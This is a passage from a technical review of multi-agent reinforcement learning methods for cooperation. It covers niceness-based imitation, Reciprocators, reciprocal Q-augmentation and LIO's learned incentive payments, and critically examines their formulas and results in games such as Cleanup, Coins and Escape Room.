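Because the difference is squared, the imitator also loses reward when it is nicer than the innovator. If the innovator is at 0, an imitator at +1 gets the same penalty as one at −1. This limits how far an innovator can exploit the imitator, but the intrinsic reward does not favour cooperation as such, since two agents that both defect match perfectly. Like inequity aversion, it penalises differences between agents, but in how they treat each other rather than in what they earn. Any push towards cooperation has to come from the environment reward, mainly from the innovator's interest in being treated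 well.

We can use the Prisoner's Dilemma to calculate how strong the intrinsic reward has to be. Each act of cooperation gives the partner 2, so an imitator that fails to return one leaves a gap of 2, which is squared to give a penalty of 4. If the penalty has weight w, returning the favour lowers the imitator's own payoff by 1 but avoids a penalty of 4w. Any weight above one quarter therefore makes the imitator play like tit-for-tat, and the innovator faces the incentive calculated above.

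In the experiments, Eccles and colleagues rescale the penalty so that its average size stays at a chosen weight, which was between 0.02 and 0.1 in all but one experiment. This maintains the incentive to match even when the gaps have become small. (The printed formula divides the penalty by its own average. Both are negative, so as written it would reward mismatches, and the average must be one of absolute values.)

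### Why the imitator also copies actions

Comparing the two agents also requires an estimate of the imitator's niceness towards the innovator. Estimating this directly would require the innovator's rewards. Eccles and colleagues instead train a neural network, the niceness network, on the innovator's states and actions and the imitator's own rewards, then feed the imitator's states and actions into the same network. In effect, the imitator's behaviour counts as nice if the imitator would have benefited had the innovator behaved that way.

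This shortcut fails when the imitator does things that the innovator rarely does. An innovator that almost never cleans provides almost no data on what cleaning is worth, so the network's estimate for an imitator that cleans could be far off. Eccles and colleagues therefore add a second term to the imitator's training:

L = c × D(π_imitator(s), π̂_innovator(s))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the influence reward described earlier, π̂ is the imitator's estimate of the innovator's policy, and c is a weight of 0.03 in Coins and 0.1 in the other games. The term keeps the imitator away from actions that the innovator would rarely take.

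The definition also means that an innovator's average niceness is zero if the estimates are accurate, however selfish it is, because V(s) averages Q(s, a) over the innovator's own policy. A theft that was already expected therefore scores close to zero. The network can detect only whether the innovator has behaved better or worse than usual, and whether the imitator behaves better than the innovator would have in its place. This may explain why, in 100 episodes of Coins that Eccles and colleagues examined from a trained pair, taking the other player's coin had an average niceness of only −0.35, although it reduces that player's reward by 2. Taking one's own coin or none scored close to zero. The network also gave negative values to moves towards the other player's coin, so V had probably fallen already by the time the innovator took it.

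To check the learned measure, Eccles and colleagues also trained imitators to match a hand-coded measure. In Coins it counts recent thefts, and in Cleanup it counts pieces of waste removed. Harvest has no obvious measure, so they scored each apple an agent eats by the number of other apples within two squares, capped at three. This is rough, because an agent that eats nothing scores zero, lower than an agent that eats from dense patches. In this version of Harvest, the social reward had a weight of 3.0, or three apples' worth on an average step, so these imitators were learning mainly from it.

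### Results in Coins, Cleanup and Harvest

In Coins, one innovator and one imitator earned more in total than two selfish learners, and a larger share of coins went to the player of the matching colour. This held for both the learned and the hand-coded measure, but neither reached the near-perfect cooperation of the planning method. The comparison is loose because Eccles and colleagues had rebuilt the game and give no side-by-side figures, but they accept that planning does better here. They think this is because a learning partner can see the effect of its defection more easily when the response is a switch between two very different policies than when it is a gradual adjustment. The threshold for partial reciprocity is consistent with this. In Coins, too, a theft gains the thief 1 and a theft in return loses it 2, so reciprocity deters theft only if each theft provokes, on average, more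 than half a theft in response.

In Cleanup, one innovator trained with four imitators. These groups cleaned far more than selfish learners did and earned much higher collective returns. The learned measure performed nearly as well as the hand-coded one, even though the imitators had to learn during training that cleaning helps others. In a typical episode, the innovator went to the river from time to time, several imitators joined it, and then everyone ate. The agents shared the cleaning fairly equally, whereas in the guilt-averse groups described earlier, two agents did most of it.

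In Harvest, the returns and sustainability of groups with the same make-up first collapsed, as they do among selfish learners, and then recovered. Groups with the hand-coded measure recovered sooner and further than those with the learned one. On Eccles and colleagues' sustainability scale, selfish learners scored 0.1, while perfectly steady eating would score 0.5. Even the trained groups came close to exhausting the apples, possibly because scarcity makes each agent's effect on the others larger and easier to learn from. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) add in *The Imitation Game*, a short conference version of the work, that outcomes in all three games were better for every agent than among selfish learners.

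Better outcomes do not prove that the imitators were responding to the innovator, so Eccles and colleagues also estimated who influenced whom in Cleanup. They trained another network to predict every agent's actions from recorded episodes, and measured how strongly its predictions for one agent relied on information about another:

| | Innovator's influence on imitators | Imitators' influence on innovator | Imitators' influence on each other | Selfish learners' influence on each other |
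|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish group | – | – | – | 0.27 |
| Hand-coded niceness | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.28 | – |
| Learned niceness | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.22 | – |

The innovator had the most influence in both kinds of group. The effect is very large with hand-coded niceness, but with learned niceness the figure of 0.35 is only moderately above the 0.27 among selfish learners, and the table gives no margins of error. The evidence that the imitators followed the innovator is therefore much weaker for the version that learns what to reciprocate.

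Two further tests in Cleanup each removed one part of the method. When imitators copied the innovator's action probabilities without the niceness reward, the group did no better than selfish learners. Such copying happens slowly, over many episodes, and does not change how an imitator responds to the innovator within an episode, so the innovator cannot learn from it. When imitators had the niceness reward without the copying term, only some runs reached cooperation.

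Eccles and colleagues then took an innovator that had learned to cooperate alongside four imitators, put several copies of it in a group and let them continue learning. Cleaning and collective reward fell quickly, because cooperation no longer benefited the innovators once the imitators were gone.

### What the imitators start with

The squared penalty builds in the imitators' motive to reciprocate, so they learn only which actions help or harm others and how to carry out a response. Because the motive is built in, it matters who would choose such an agent. In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, an owner who expects to meet a selfish learner does better with a reciprocating agent, which can bring both players to −1, than with a selfish one, which ends up at −2. Reciprocity can therefore be in an owner's interest in a way that unconditional concern for others is not.

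In the five-player games, the argument covers only the innovator, because each imitator compares itself only with the innovator. If one of the four imitators stopped cleaning, the other three would still be penalized for failing to match the innovator, and they would have no reason to retaliate. An owner could replace its imitator with a selfish agent and lose only its share of the benefit from the missing cleaning. None of the experiments combined imitators with more than one innovator, so they do not show whether reciprocity survives a second selfish agent. Eccles and colleagues compare the arrangement to leadership by example and suggest extending it to a group in which all the imitators match one another.

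Using one network for both agents also requires a symmetric game, in which both have the same possible states and actions, see the same thing in the same situation, and receive the same payoffs. Coins was not symmetric at first because each player has its own colour, so Eccles and colleagues swapped the colours in what the innovator sees. They state that the approach does not apply to asymmetric games. Among Demir and colleagues' unequal agents, for instance, an imitator that earns 0.5 per apple would misjudge the effect of its actions on an agent that earns 1.5.

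Finally, training the imitator requires the innovator's states and actions, including those the imitator cannot see. Eccles and colleagues defend this by noting that people infer such things about others automatically, and they leave it to future work to build agents that can do the same. The method does not need other agents' rewards, though, which inequity aversion requires at every step.

### Keeping a balance of influence

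Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, do without a designated leader. Their agents, called Reciprocators, can train alongside any other learner, including another Reciprocator. Like Eccles and colleagues, they measure how much one agent's action changes another's expected return compared with what that agent would usually do. They call this value influence and write it as VI. The Reciprocator r then keeps a balance with its partner i:

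B(t) = B(t−1) + VI(i on r) − VI(r on i)

The balance rises when the partner helps the Reciprocator or the Reciprocator harms the partner, and falls in the opposite cases. At each step, the Reciprocator's intrinsic reward is

r(t) = B(t−1) × VI(r on i)

The Reciprocator earns intrinsic reward for helping its partner when its balance is positive and for harming its partner when the balance is negative. Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate half the time, and ignore later rounds. Cooperating then has an influence of +1 on the other player, and defecting has an influence of −1. If the partner cooperates while the Reciprocator defects, the balance rises from 0 to 2. In the next round, the Reciprocator's intrinsic reward is +2 for cooperating and −2 for defecting. That difference of 4 outweighs the 1 point of game payoff it gives up by cooperating. The balance does not fade with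 time, as niceness does in Eccles and colleagues' method, so the Reciprocator stops retaliating when the two sides are even.

The Reciprocator estimates its effect on the partner from the partner's actual rewards, so in principle it does not need a symmetric game, though both games in the experiments are symmetric. It does need to observe the full state of the game and everyone's actions and rewards, so Zhou and colleagues give up the main informational advantage of the niceness network.

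They tested Reciprocators in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against selfish learners and three methods of opponent shaping, which choose behaviour for its effect on how another agent learns. LOLA, Foerster and colleagues' method, anticipates the partner's next learning update. Multi-agent model-agnostic meta-learning (M-MAML) learns a starting policy that takes both agents' later updates into account. Model-free opponent shaping (MFOS) practises over many complete training runs against its partner. The average rewards per round, where −1 is mutual cooperation and −2 mutual defection, were:

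| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish and selfish | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| Reciprocator and selfish | −1.03 | −1.06 |
| Reciprocator and Reciprocator | −1.06 | −1.06 |
| Reciprocator and LOLA | −1.05 | −1.08 |
| Reciprocator and M-MAML | −1.05 | −1.13 |
| Reciprocator and MFOS | −1.06 | −0.98 |
| MFOS and selfish | −0.65 | −1.88 |

The Reciprocator brought every partner close to full cooperation, and MFOS exploited it only slightly. Against a selfish learner, the Reciprocator earned nearly one point more than another selfish learner did, so here too a self-interested owner could prefer it. But MFOS earned still more against selfish learners by exploiting them, so an owner able to use MFOS would have a reason to choose it instead.

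In Coins, a selfish learner that trained with a Reciprocator came to prefer coins of its own colour, and both earned positive rewards. The learner picked up about as many coins as before, so it had changed which coins it took. MFOS, by contrast, kept its partner's score down by reaching the coins first. Two Reciprocators averaged about 8 points per 32-step episode, compared with about 2 in Foerster and colleagues' report for LOLA when it has to estimate its partner's policy. (Zhou and colleagues' text gives the loss from a stolen coin as 1 and their figure as 2. Only a loss of 2 fits their statement that indiscriminate collecting earns nothing on average.)

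When Zhou and colleagues had a Reciprocator and a selfish learner learn the Prisoner's Dilemma from simulated play, the Reciprocator's rate of cooperation sometimes rose and fell in cycles. They trace this to the property noted above for niceness. Once the partner cooperates reliably, the Reciprocator comes to expect it, and the partner's measured influence drops to zero. That leaves only the environment reward, so the Reciprocator starts to defect, and the partner's behaviour worsens until there is something to reciprocate again. Zhou and colleagues do base the estimate of the partner's normal behaviour on several past episodes, but to make it harder for the partner to manipulate, not to prevent these cycles.

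Zhou and colleagues still choose the weight between the intrinsic and environment rewards by hand, using 5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 1 in Coins. Coins is also a weak test of memory, because the current state of the board often reveals what the players have recently done. They lacked the computing power for a set of games designed to test longer histories, and both of their games have only two players.

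### Reciprocity from an agent's own rewards

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, drop the requirement to see other agents' rewards and also allow some inequality between players. Their agent i learns an ordinary value function Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, aⱼ) for its own action aᵢ and its partner's action aⱼ, from its own rewards. A separate model predicts the partner's response âⱼ to each action that the agent might take. The agent then evaluates its options with

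Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, aⱼ) + α Qᵢ(s, âⱼ, aᵢ)

The second term is the value the agent would receive in its partner's position, so it stands in for the partner's reward. In Morri and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent receives 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 4 for exploiting a cooperator and 0 for being exploited. If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3α and defecting 4 + 0α. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth 0 + 4α and defecting 1 + α. In both cases, cooperating is better when α is above one third.

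Such an agent cooperates with anyone, so it is easy to exploit. Against PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, it averaged 0.7 per round while its partner averaged 3.7. Morri and colleagues therefore train a second policy with a minus sign before the swapped term, which makes harming the partner worthwhile. The agent starts with the cooperative policy and keeps a running total of how much its partner's actions hurt it compared with cooperative ones. When the total passes a threshold, the agent uses the harmful policy for a fixed number of steps, then resets the total and cooperates again. This is close to Lerer and Peysakhovich's rule, except that the agent can learn both policies during play.

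With switching, the agent led a PPO agent to cooperate in games where two PPO agents had failed to cooperate with each other. The figures below show the pair's total reward per round while both agents were learning. In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10 and gains by naming one slightly lower than the other player's.

| | Two PPO agents | PPO and switching agent | Highest possible |
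|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 | 5.99 | 6 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 7.98 | 8 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 14 | 16.8 | 20 |

When Morri and colleagues trained the switching agent's policies beforehand and kept them fixed, the total in the Traveler's Dilemma rose to 19.3.

The players can have different payoffs. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the second player received 7 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, and two cooperative agents of this type still reached the best total. But both players must have the same actions available, and their payoffs must rank the outcomes in the same order, so the method would not suit a game in which only one player can clean. The agent must also see the whole state and its partner's actions. Morri and colleagues say that the agent needs no access to its partner's policy, but their formula for training the agent's policy includes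 the partner's policy. They do not explain what replaces it when the partner is an outside algorithm.

They say that their approach, unlike that of Eccles and colleagues, leaves the reward function unchanged. This is true, but the motive to reciprocate is still built in, through the way the agent evaluates actions and through a switching rule whose threshold and duration the designers set.

Switching was less useful in a two-player version of Cleanup on a four-by-five grid, where agents can also zap each other out of action for a few steps. The total reward was 14 for two PPO agents, 16 for a PPO agent with the switching agent, and 18 for a PPO agent with the unconditionally cooperative agent. The ranges overlap, so the order is uncertain. The switching agent fired its zapper far more often than cooperative agents did among themselves, and its partner cleaned somewhat more. But a zapped agent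 cannot clean, so the punishment also interrupted work both agents needed.

Morri and colleagues restrict the method to two players because then only the other player can have defected, and only that player is affected by the response. In a larger group, an agent that stops cleaning to respond to one free-rider also hurts the rest. Eccles and colleagues avoid this by having all the imitators respond to the same innovator. The alternative is an action that affects only the free-rider, such as a fine or a payment.

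## How can an agent learn what to pay others?

An agent can direct a payment at a single other agent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, any payment between 1 and 2 for each act of cooperation benefits both players. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduces LIO, a method in which agents must discover such payments themselves. LIO trains each agent to pay whatever increases its own environment reward. An owner who cares only about that reward therefore has a reason to use LIO, but not to build in a concern for others.

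### Why agents don't simply learn to pay

The obvious approach is to add paying to an agent's actions and have it learn when paying is worthwhile through ordinary reinforcement learning. Some researchers have done this and call it gifting. Yang and colleagues designed a small game, Escape Room, in which this approach tends to fail.

Each player in Escape Room can be in one of three places: the start, a lever or a door. A player at the door gets a reward of +10 and ends the episode if enough others are at the lever. Players get −1 for going to the lever, −1 for any other move if too few players are at the lever, and 0 for staying put. If nobody gets out, the episode ends after five steps. In the two-player game, one player has to pull the lever, so the best possible total reward is 10 − 1 = 9. In the three-player game, two have to pull it, so the best total is 10 − 2 = 8.

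Escape Room does not meet the conditions for a symmetric social dilemma given earlier, because if two players both pull the lever, each loses 1 and neither leaves. A good outcome requires the players to do different things. The player at the lever ends up worse off than if it had stayed put, so a selfish player has no reason to go there without a payment.

Suppose player A always goes to the door and player B pulls the lever with probability q. A gains 10 if B pulls and loses 1 if B does not. If A also pays x for each pull, its expected reward from one step is

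10q − (1 − q) − xq = 11q − 1 − xq

As long as q stays the same, the slope of this reward with respect to x is −q, so a larger payment only loses reward. Paying becomes worthwhile because q rises as B learns, and the full slope is

(11 − x) × dq/dx − q

where dq/dx is how much more often B pulls if the payment is slightly larger. An ordinary learning algorithm credits an action with the rewards that follow it in the same episode. But B's policy changes between episodes, and usually over many of them. Within an episode dq/dx is zero, so A learns to stop paying. By the time B pulls the lever more often, A may be doing something else, and its algorithm will credit that instead.

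One remedy is to hold the payments fixed for many episodes and judge them by how the partner behaves at the end. Yang and colleagues tested this on a version of Escape Room in which only one player can leave and only the other can pull the lever. The total return improved, but much more slowly than with LIO, because each trial of a payment took many episodes. To keep the trials from becoming even longer, they had to give the partner a simple learning algorithm that adapts quickly. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), which introduced the MFOS method that Zhou and colleagues tested, also influences a partner over many of its updates. LIO instead calculates how a payment changes the partner's next update.

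### How LIO works

An LIO agent has two parts. Its policy, with adjustable numbers θ, chooses its moves. Its incentive function, with adjustable numbers η, takes in what the agent observes and the actions all the other agents have just chosen, and sets a payment for each of them. In the experiments this function is a small neural network with outputs between zero and a cap, which was 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 2 in the other games. Yang and colleagues chose caps high enough to outweigh what an agent loses by cooperating. Because payments cannot be negative, LIO agents can reward each other but not fine each other. They also cannot pay themselves.

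Training repeats a cycle of four steps. First, the agents play an episode and pay one another as they go. At each moment agent j receives

rⱼ = rⱼ(env) + Σᵢ rᵢⱼ(oᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

The first term is j's environment reward. The second is the sum of the payments j receives from every other agent i. Each payment depends on what i observes (oᵢ) and on the actions of all agents except i (a₋ᵢ).

Second, each recipient learns from the episode by an ordinary policy-gradient update:

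θ̂ⱼ = θⱼ + β Σₜ Gⱼ(t) ∇ log πⱼ(aⱼ(t) | oⱼ(t))

Here β is the learning rate and Gⱼ(t) is the discounted total of everything j received from step t onwards. The update treats payments and environment rewards alike, so the new policy θ̂ⱼ depends on the other agents' incentive functions, which determine what they paid j.

Third, the agents play another episode with their new policies. This shows each giver how the others behave after learning from its payments.

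Fourth, each giver i adjusts its incentive function to increase

Jᵢ − αLᵢ

Jᵢ is the giver's expected environment return under the new policies, Lᵢ is the discounted sum of the payments it made in the first episode, and α sets how much those payments count. Jᵢ excludes payments the giver receives because its policy already learns from them. An LIO agent therefore pays others to change what they do in the game, not to get paid in return.

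To find out which way to adjust η, the giver follows the chain from payment to learning to behaviour:

∂Jᵢ/∂ηᵢ = Σⱼ (∂θ̂ⱼ/∂ηᵢ) × (∂Jᵢ/∂θ̂ⱼ)

The first factor describes how j's new policy would have differed if i had paid slightly differently. It comes from differentiating the recipient's update:

∂θ̂ⱼ/∂ηᵢ = β Σₜ ∇ log πⱼ(aⱼ(t) | oⱼ(t)) × ∂Gⱼ(t)/∂ηᵢ

The second factor describes how a change in j's policy affects i's own return:

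∂Jᵢ/∂θ̂ⱼ = E[ Qᵢ(s, a) ∇ log π̂ⱼ(aⱼ | oⱼ) ]

This is the policy-gradient formula from the start, except that it combines one agent's policy with another agent's returns. In Escape Room, paying B more for pulling the lever would have made B's new policy pull it more often, and A's return is higher when B does, so A raises its payment for that action. LIO thus estimates the derivative dq/dx in the earlier calculation.

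A LOLA agent also takes its partner's next update into account, but it can influence that update only through ordinary moves in the game. An LIO agent has a separate channel for payments, so it doesn't have to use its moves to influence others. LIO also measures the result of a payment only after the recipient has learned from it.

To test whether this waiting matters, Yang and colleagues tried a variant in the fixed-role Escape Room that used a single episode for both updates and corrected statistically for the change in policy. The giver earned less, its results varied more between runs, and it gave more reward than it needed to.

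### What giving costs

LIO penalizes an agent for the incentives it gives only through the term αLᵢ, which affects how its incentive function learns but not how its policy learns. It does not subtract the incentives from the giver's reward. Yang and colleagues argue that the policy should not lose reward for incentives it does not choose.

They found that the results were sensitive to α. If α is too large, the payments shrink to zero before the recipients have had time to respond, and if it is zero, agents may go on paying for no benefit. The equations suggest that the right value is so small because the cost term counts the whole payment at once, while the measured benefit reflects only a single update to the recipient's policy. The size of that update is proportional to β, which was between 0.0001 and 0.001, so the measured benefit is tiny even if repeating the payment many times would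 transform the recipient's behaviour.

In Cleanup, Yang and colleagues set α to 0.0001, so giving away 1 unit of reward counted as a loss of 0.0001 for the giver, while the recipient got the full unit. In Escape Room, they kept α at 1 but applied the penalty for giving in a separate update, with a learning rate one tenth of that for the benefit. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) asked for a systematic test of different α values and suspected that a smaller penalty would blur the roles that the agents take on. Yang and colleagues agreed in their author response that such a test would be informative, and suggested that α might adapt during training, staying small until the agents have learned the effects of the rewards they give.

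### The Prisoner's Dilemma with payments

The Prisoner's Dilemma is simple enough to follow every step by hand. Suppose the recipient cooperates with probability p and the giver with probability q. The giver pays x when the recipient cooperates and y when it defects. With the payoffs used earlier, the recipient's expected reward per round is

−2 − p + 2q + px + (1 − p)y

Its slope with respect to p is x − y − 1. The recipient therefore learns to cooperate more if the payment for cooperating exceeds the payment for defecting by more than 1, which is what cooperating costs it. After one update, its probability of cooperating is

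p̂ = p + k(x − y − 1)

where k is the learning rate divided by 1 − γ, because the game continues indefinitely and γ discounts each later round.

The giver's environment reward per round is now −2 − q + 2p̂. Each unit of the partner's cooperation adds 2 to this reward, so the reward's slope is 2k with respect to x and −2k with respect to y. Every update therefore raises x, the payment for cooperating, and lowers y, the payment for defecting, by the same amount, whatever either player is doing. Eventually the gap between x and y exceeds 1, and p then rises with every update. The other player pays according to the same rule, so both end up cooperating. Yang and colleagues use this argument to prove that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation.

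If the learning rates and discount from their experiments (0.001 for both the policy and the incentive function, and γ = 0.99) are applied directly to the probabilities and payments, k is 0.1, and each update raises x by 0.02 and lowers y by 0.02. If both payments start at 1.5, the gap between them takes about 25 updates to reach 1. Meanwhile, the recipient is still learning to defect. If p starts at 0.5, it falls by 0.1 in the first update and reaches zero by the sixth.

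The proof does not deal with this, because its formula lets p fall below zero and come back. A real probability cannot go below zero, and once it reaches zero, a slightly higher payment has no effect until the gap exceeds 1. A giver that took this limit into account would have no slope to follow and would stop adjusting its payments. In the experiments, Yang and colleagues made agents choose some of their actions at random. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the share of random actions started at 100% and fell to 1% over the first 5,000 episodes, so recipients kept cooperating now and then while the givers learned.

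The proof also leaves payments out of the giver's reward, and Yang and colleagues do the same in the matching experiment by setting α to zero. As a result, nothing keeps x from rising above 2, where a giver paying out of its own reward would lose more than it gained from the partner's cooperation. Sun, Pieroth and colleagues (2022), in *On Learning Stable Cooperation in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with Paid Incentives*, point out that such agents create new reward instead of transferring it. They show that when givers do pay, two agents that start out identical are certain to keep cooperating only if they learn their policies fast enough.

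This payoff table is also part of the reason the payments grow steadily, because the partner's cooperation is worth 2 whether the giver cooperates or defects. Sun and colleagues note that in other versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the payments grow faster or slower depending on how cooperative the players currently are.

In the experiment, agents learned from sampled play and could see what both had done in the previous round. Over 20 runs of 60,000 short episodes, pairs of LIO agents reached a joint reward close to −2 per round, which is what mutual cooperation gives. Mutual defection gives −4. LOLA had already done about as well in this game without payments. When only one of the two agents could pay, it learned to make its partner cooperate while it defected.

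### Results in Escape Room

Escape Room separates the methods more clearly. Yang and colleagues compared LIO with ordinary policy-gradient learners and with learners that had a give-reward action. One kind could send a fixed amount, for which they tried values of 2, 1.5 and 1.1, and the other could choose any amount up to 2. They gave LOLA agents the same two kinds of action. Each method had 20 runs:

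| | Result with two and three players |
|---|---|
| LIO | Close to the best totals of 9 and 8 |
| Policy gradient, no payments | Negative total: players stay at the start or crowd the door |
| Policy gradient with give-reward actions | Solves the game in some runs, with large differences between them |
| LOLA with give-reward actions | Solves the game in some runs, with large differences between them |

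Treating payment as an ordinary action therefore makes success harder but not impossible. Agents that explore make some payments at random, and in some runs these probably taught the partner to pull the lever before the giver had learned to stop paying. This doesn't happen reliably. In the fixed-role version of the game, a LOLA agent with a fixed payment, paired with an ordinary learner, found the solution in only 2 of 20 runs.

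The standard LIO agent differentiates through its partner's actual update, which requires access to the parameters of the partner's policy. Yang and colleagues also tested a decentralised version. After each episode, its agents fit a model of the partner's policy to the partner's observed actions, then calculate how that model would learn from the payments. They still need to know what the partner observes and earns. These agents also solved both games, but learned more slowly.

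To see who was paying whom, Yang and colleagues sorted the trained agents into "winners", which mostly went to the door, and "cooperators", which mostly went to the lever. Cooperators had received payments for pulling the lever and very little for anything else. Payments to winners fell almost to zero, because a cooperator gains nothing by paying an agent that leaves anyway, and the cost term removes payments that bring no benefit.

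According to the author response, cooperators in the three-player game still received between 0.5 and 1 after 50,000 episodes, less than the 1 point they lost by going to the lever. Yang and colleagues offer an explanation for a similar result with an ordinary learner as recipient: once its policy favours the lever and it explores less, it may never return to staying put, even though that would now be better. On this account, LIO's incentives both compensate recipients for each act and train them to cooperate, and the training continues to have an effect after the incentives shrink.

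A reviewer was concerned that the largest experiment in the submitted paper had only three agents. Yang and colleagues responded with a five-player game in which three players have to pull the lever. LIO reached the best possible total of 17, with two players leaving and three losing 1 each. Yang and colleagues also pointed out that a giver's gradient has one term for each recipient, so each giver's computation grows only linearly with group size. Their response answers the concern about computation, but it gives less evidence about whether a large group can work out who should reward whom in a game where, unlike in Escape Room, the useful actions take many steps.

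### A cleaner and a paying harvester

Cleanup is such a game, but Yang and colleagues used a much simpler version. It has two agents instead of the five in Hughes and colleagues' version, and its maps are 7 by 7 and 10 by 10 squares. Episodes last 50 steps. The agents always face upwards, have no beam for removing each other from play, and can see the whole map. On the larger map, apples grow more slowly and stop growing at 40% waste instead of 60%.

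Yang and colleagues argue that the fixed direction makes the dilemma harder, because an agent must go to the river to clean instead of firing its beam from the apple field, which makes cleaning a greater personal sacrifice. But two agents with few moves and a full view of the map have much less to learn than five agents that each see only part of a larger one. A giver with a single partner can also tell whose cleaning made the apples grow.

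The designers also helped the givers by picking out the relevant action in advance. In this game, the incentive function received an image of the map and a signal showing which agents had just fired their cleaning beams, instead of the agents' full actions. The giver still had to learn that firing the beam is worth rewarding and to tell from the image whether the beam had removed any waste.

Yang and colleagues ran each method five times. They compared LIO with selfish actor-critic learners (policy-gradient learners that also estimate the value of each state), the same learners with give-reward actions, and guilt-averse agents with Hughes and colleagues' weight of 0.05. LIO agents collected significantly more apples than any of these on both maps. They came close to the approximate upper limit set by a pair trained centrally to maximise the joint reward.

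In the LIO pairs, one agent specialised in cleaning while the other collected almost all the apples. By the end of training, only the harvester gave rewards to its partner. Selfish agents also learned to clean, but then both rushed to the apples, which wasted effort and let the river fill with waste again. The guilt-averse pairs competed for apples too.

Guilt produced a similar division of work in Hughes and colleagues' groups, but an LIO cleaner needs no built-in penalty because the harvester pays it to clean. The harvester does so because cleaning produces more apples for it to eat. An unequal split of the apples is easier to sustain when the cleaners are paid.

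Yang and colleagues also argue that LIO would compare well with Jaques and colleagues' influence bonus, because inequity aversion outscored that bonus in the five-agent Cleanup and LIO beat inequity aversion in the reduced game. This inference is weak because it assumes that a ranking from one game holds in a much smaller one, and it omits the version of the influence bonus based on predicted actions, which did better than inequity aversion.

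Later experiments with LIO in the reduced game gave mixed results. *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares* (2023) found the same division of work on the smaller map, but *LOPT* (2023) found that LIO no longer learned efficient policies on either map once the agents could turn.

### Payments that drift

Even in the original experiments, the incentives did not stay accurate. Yang and colleagues tested the harvester's incentive function at intervals during training by pairing it with three scripted partners. One cleaned waste, another fired the cleaning beam but missed, and a third moved in the river without cleaning. After 10,000, 30,000 and 35,000 episodes on the smaller map, the harvester gave significantly more reward to the partner that cleaned waste than to the one that missed. It had learned to reward cleaning and not just firing the beam. After 40,000 episodes, it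 also rewarded the partner that missed.

When the reviewers asked why, Yang and colleagues answered that the harvester's real partner had by then learned to clean successfully every time. Because the partner never missed, a reward for missing no longer had any effect in training, and nothing kept the incentive function from "forgetting" the difference. The tiny cost term does not prevent this, since it counts only rewards that the agent actually gives. Eccles and colleagues' niceness network has a related weakness with rare actions.

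Wrong payments can also do harm during training. Around episode 30,000 on the smaller map, an agent that had been cleaning consistently stopped for a while. Yang and colleagues attribute such lapses to exploration, because all the agents keep trying random actions and an agent may change its behaviour if it happens to receive payments for the wrong ones.

They nevertheless recommend more exploration to prevent drift. If partners keep making mistakes, the giver has to keep distinguishing good actions from bad ones. As evidence, they point out that payments stayed correct in Escape Room, where agents chose at least 10% of their actions at random in the two-player game and 30% in the three-player game, compared with 5% in Cleanup. This fits the explanation but does not test it, because Escape Room is also far simpler, with only three actions. More exploration can also hurt performance, since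 an agent that acts at random 30% of the time often fails to do its job.

Drift does little damage while the same two agents stay together, because the cleaner continues to clean and the harvester continues to learn. It matters more if someone freezes the incentive function or pairs it with a new agent that has not yet learned to clean. In *Empirical Robustness Analysis of Learning to Incentivize Other Self-interested Agents*, Guresti, Vanlioglu and Ure (2025) froze the incentive functions in Cleanup, made the agents explore again, and found that the payments did not reliably keep the system stable.

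## What does LIO assume, and what happens when the assumptions fail?

Guresti and colleagues changed one of LIO's conditions, that givers keep learning alongside the same partners. LIO also depends on its agents knowing a great deal about one another, accepting every reward they are offered, and losing little or none of their own reward when they give some away. Agents with different owners would seldom meet all these conditions.

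### What a giver has to know

Even the decentralised version of LIO, which estimates a partner's parameters, needs the partner's observations, actions and rewards, and it assumes that the partner uses reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues argue that these requirements impose no extra restriction, because an agent could not reward others sensibly without the same information.

People often need less information about each other than LIO assumes. A customer can buy bread without knowing the baker's costs, because the baker will refuse a price that is too low. LIO recipients cannot refuse a reward, so the giver has to work out by itself how large a reward is enough.

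Yang and colleagues' evidence for the decentralised version also comes from an easy case, Escape Room, where every agent sees the positions of all the others. The agents commit to their moves and disclose them before anyone gives a reward, and each can see how much the others have received so far in the episode. The giver therefore has little to estimate apart from the recipient's policy. In the full version of Cleanup, each agent sees only its own surroundings, so a giver would first have to guess what the recipient had seen.

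Even with perfect information, the giver looks only one update ahead, but an incentive may take many updates to change what a partner does. Yang and colleagues suggest holding the incentive function fixed for several updates and calculating the combined effect of those updates.

### What a payment costs

LIO doesn't penalize agents for giving rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and it barely penalizes them in Cleanup. A Cleanup harvester that gave the maximum reward of 2 at each of the 50 steps would give away 100 units, but the penalty in the objective that trains its incentive function would be at most 0.01.

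The cost has its full weight of 1 in Escape Room, but doubling that weight would have changed little. Yang and colleagues trained the cost and the benefit with separate copies of Adam, an algorithm that rescales gradients so that the size of each step depends mainly on the learning rate. The learning rate for the cost was ten times lower, so incentives could grow quickly while they brought a consistent benefit, and shrank slowly once they brought none.

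In the Prisoner's Dilemma, subtracting incentives in full from the giver's reward can lead it to offer less. With the learning rate and discount used earlier, a small increase in the incentive for cooperation raises the giver's reward per round by 0.2 per unit of increase, through one update of the recipient. If the giver counts its incentives in full, the increase also lowers its reward per round by p per unit, where p is the recipient's probability of cooperating. At p = 0.5 the loss is larger than the gain, so the giver lowers the incentive.

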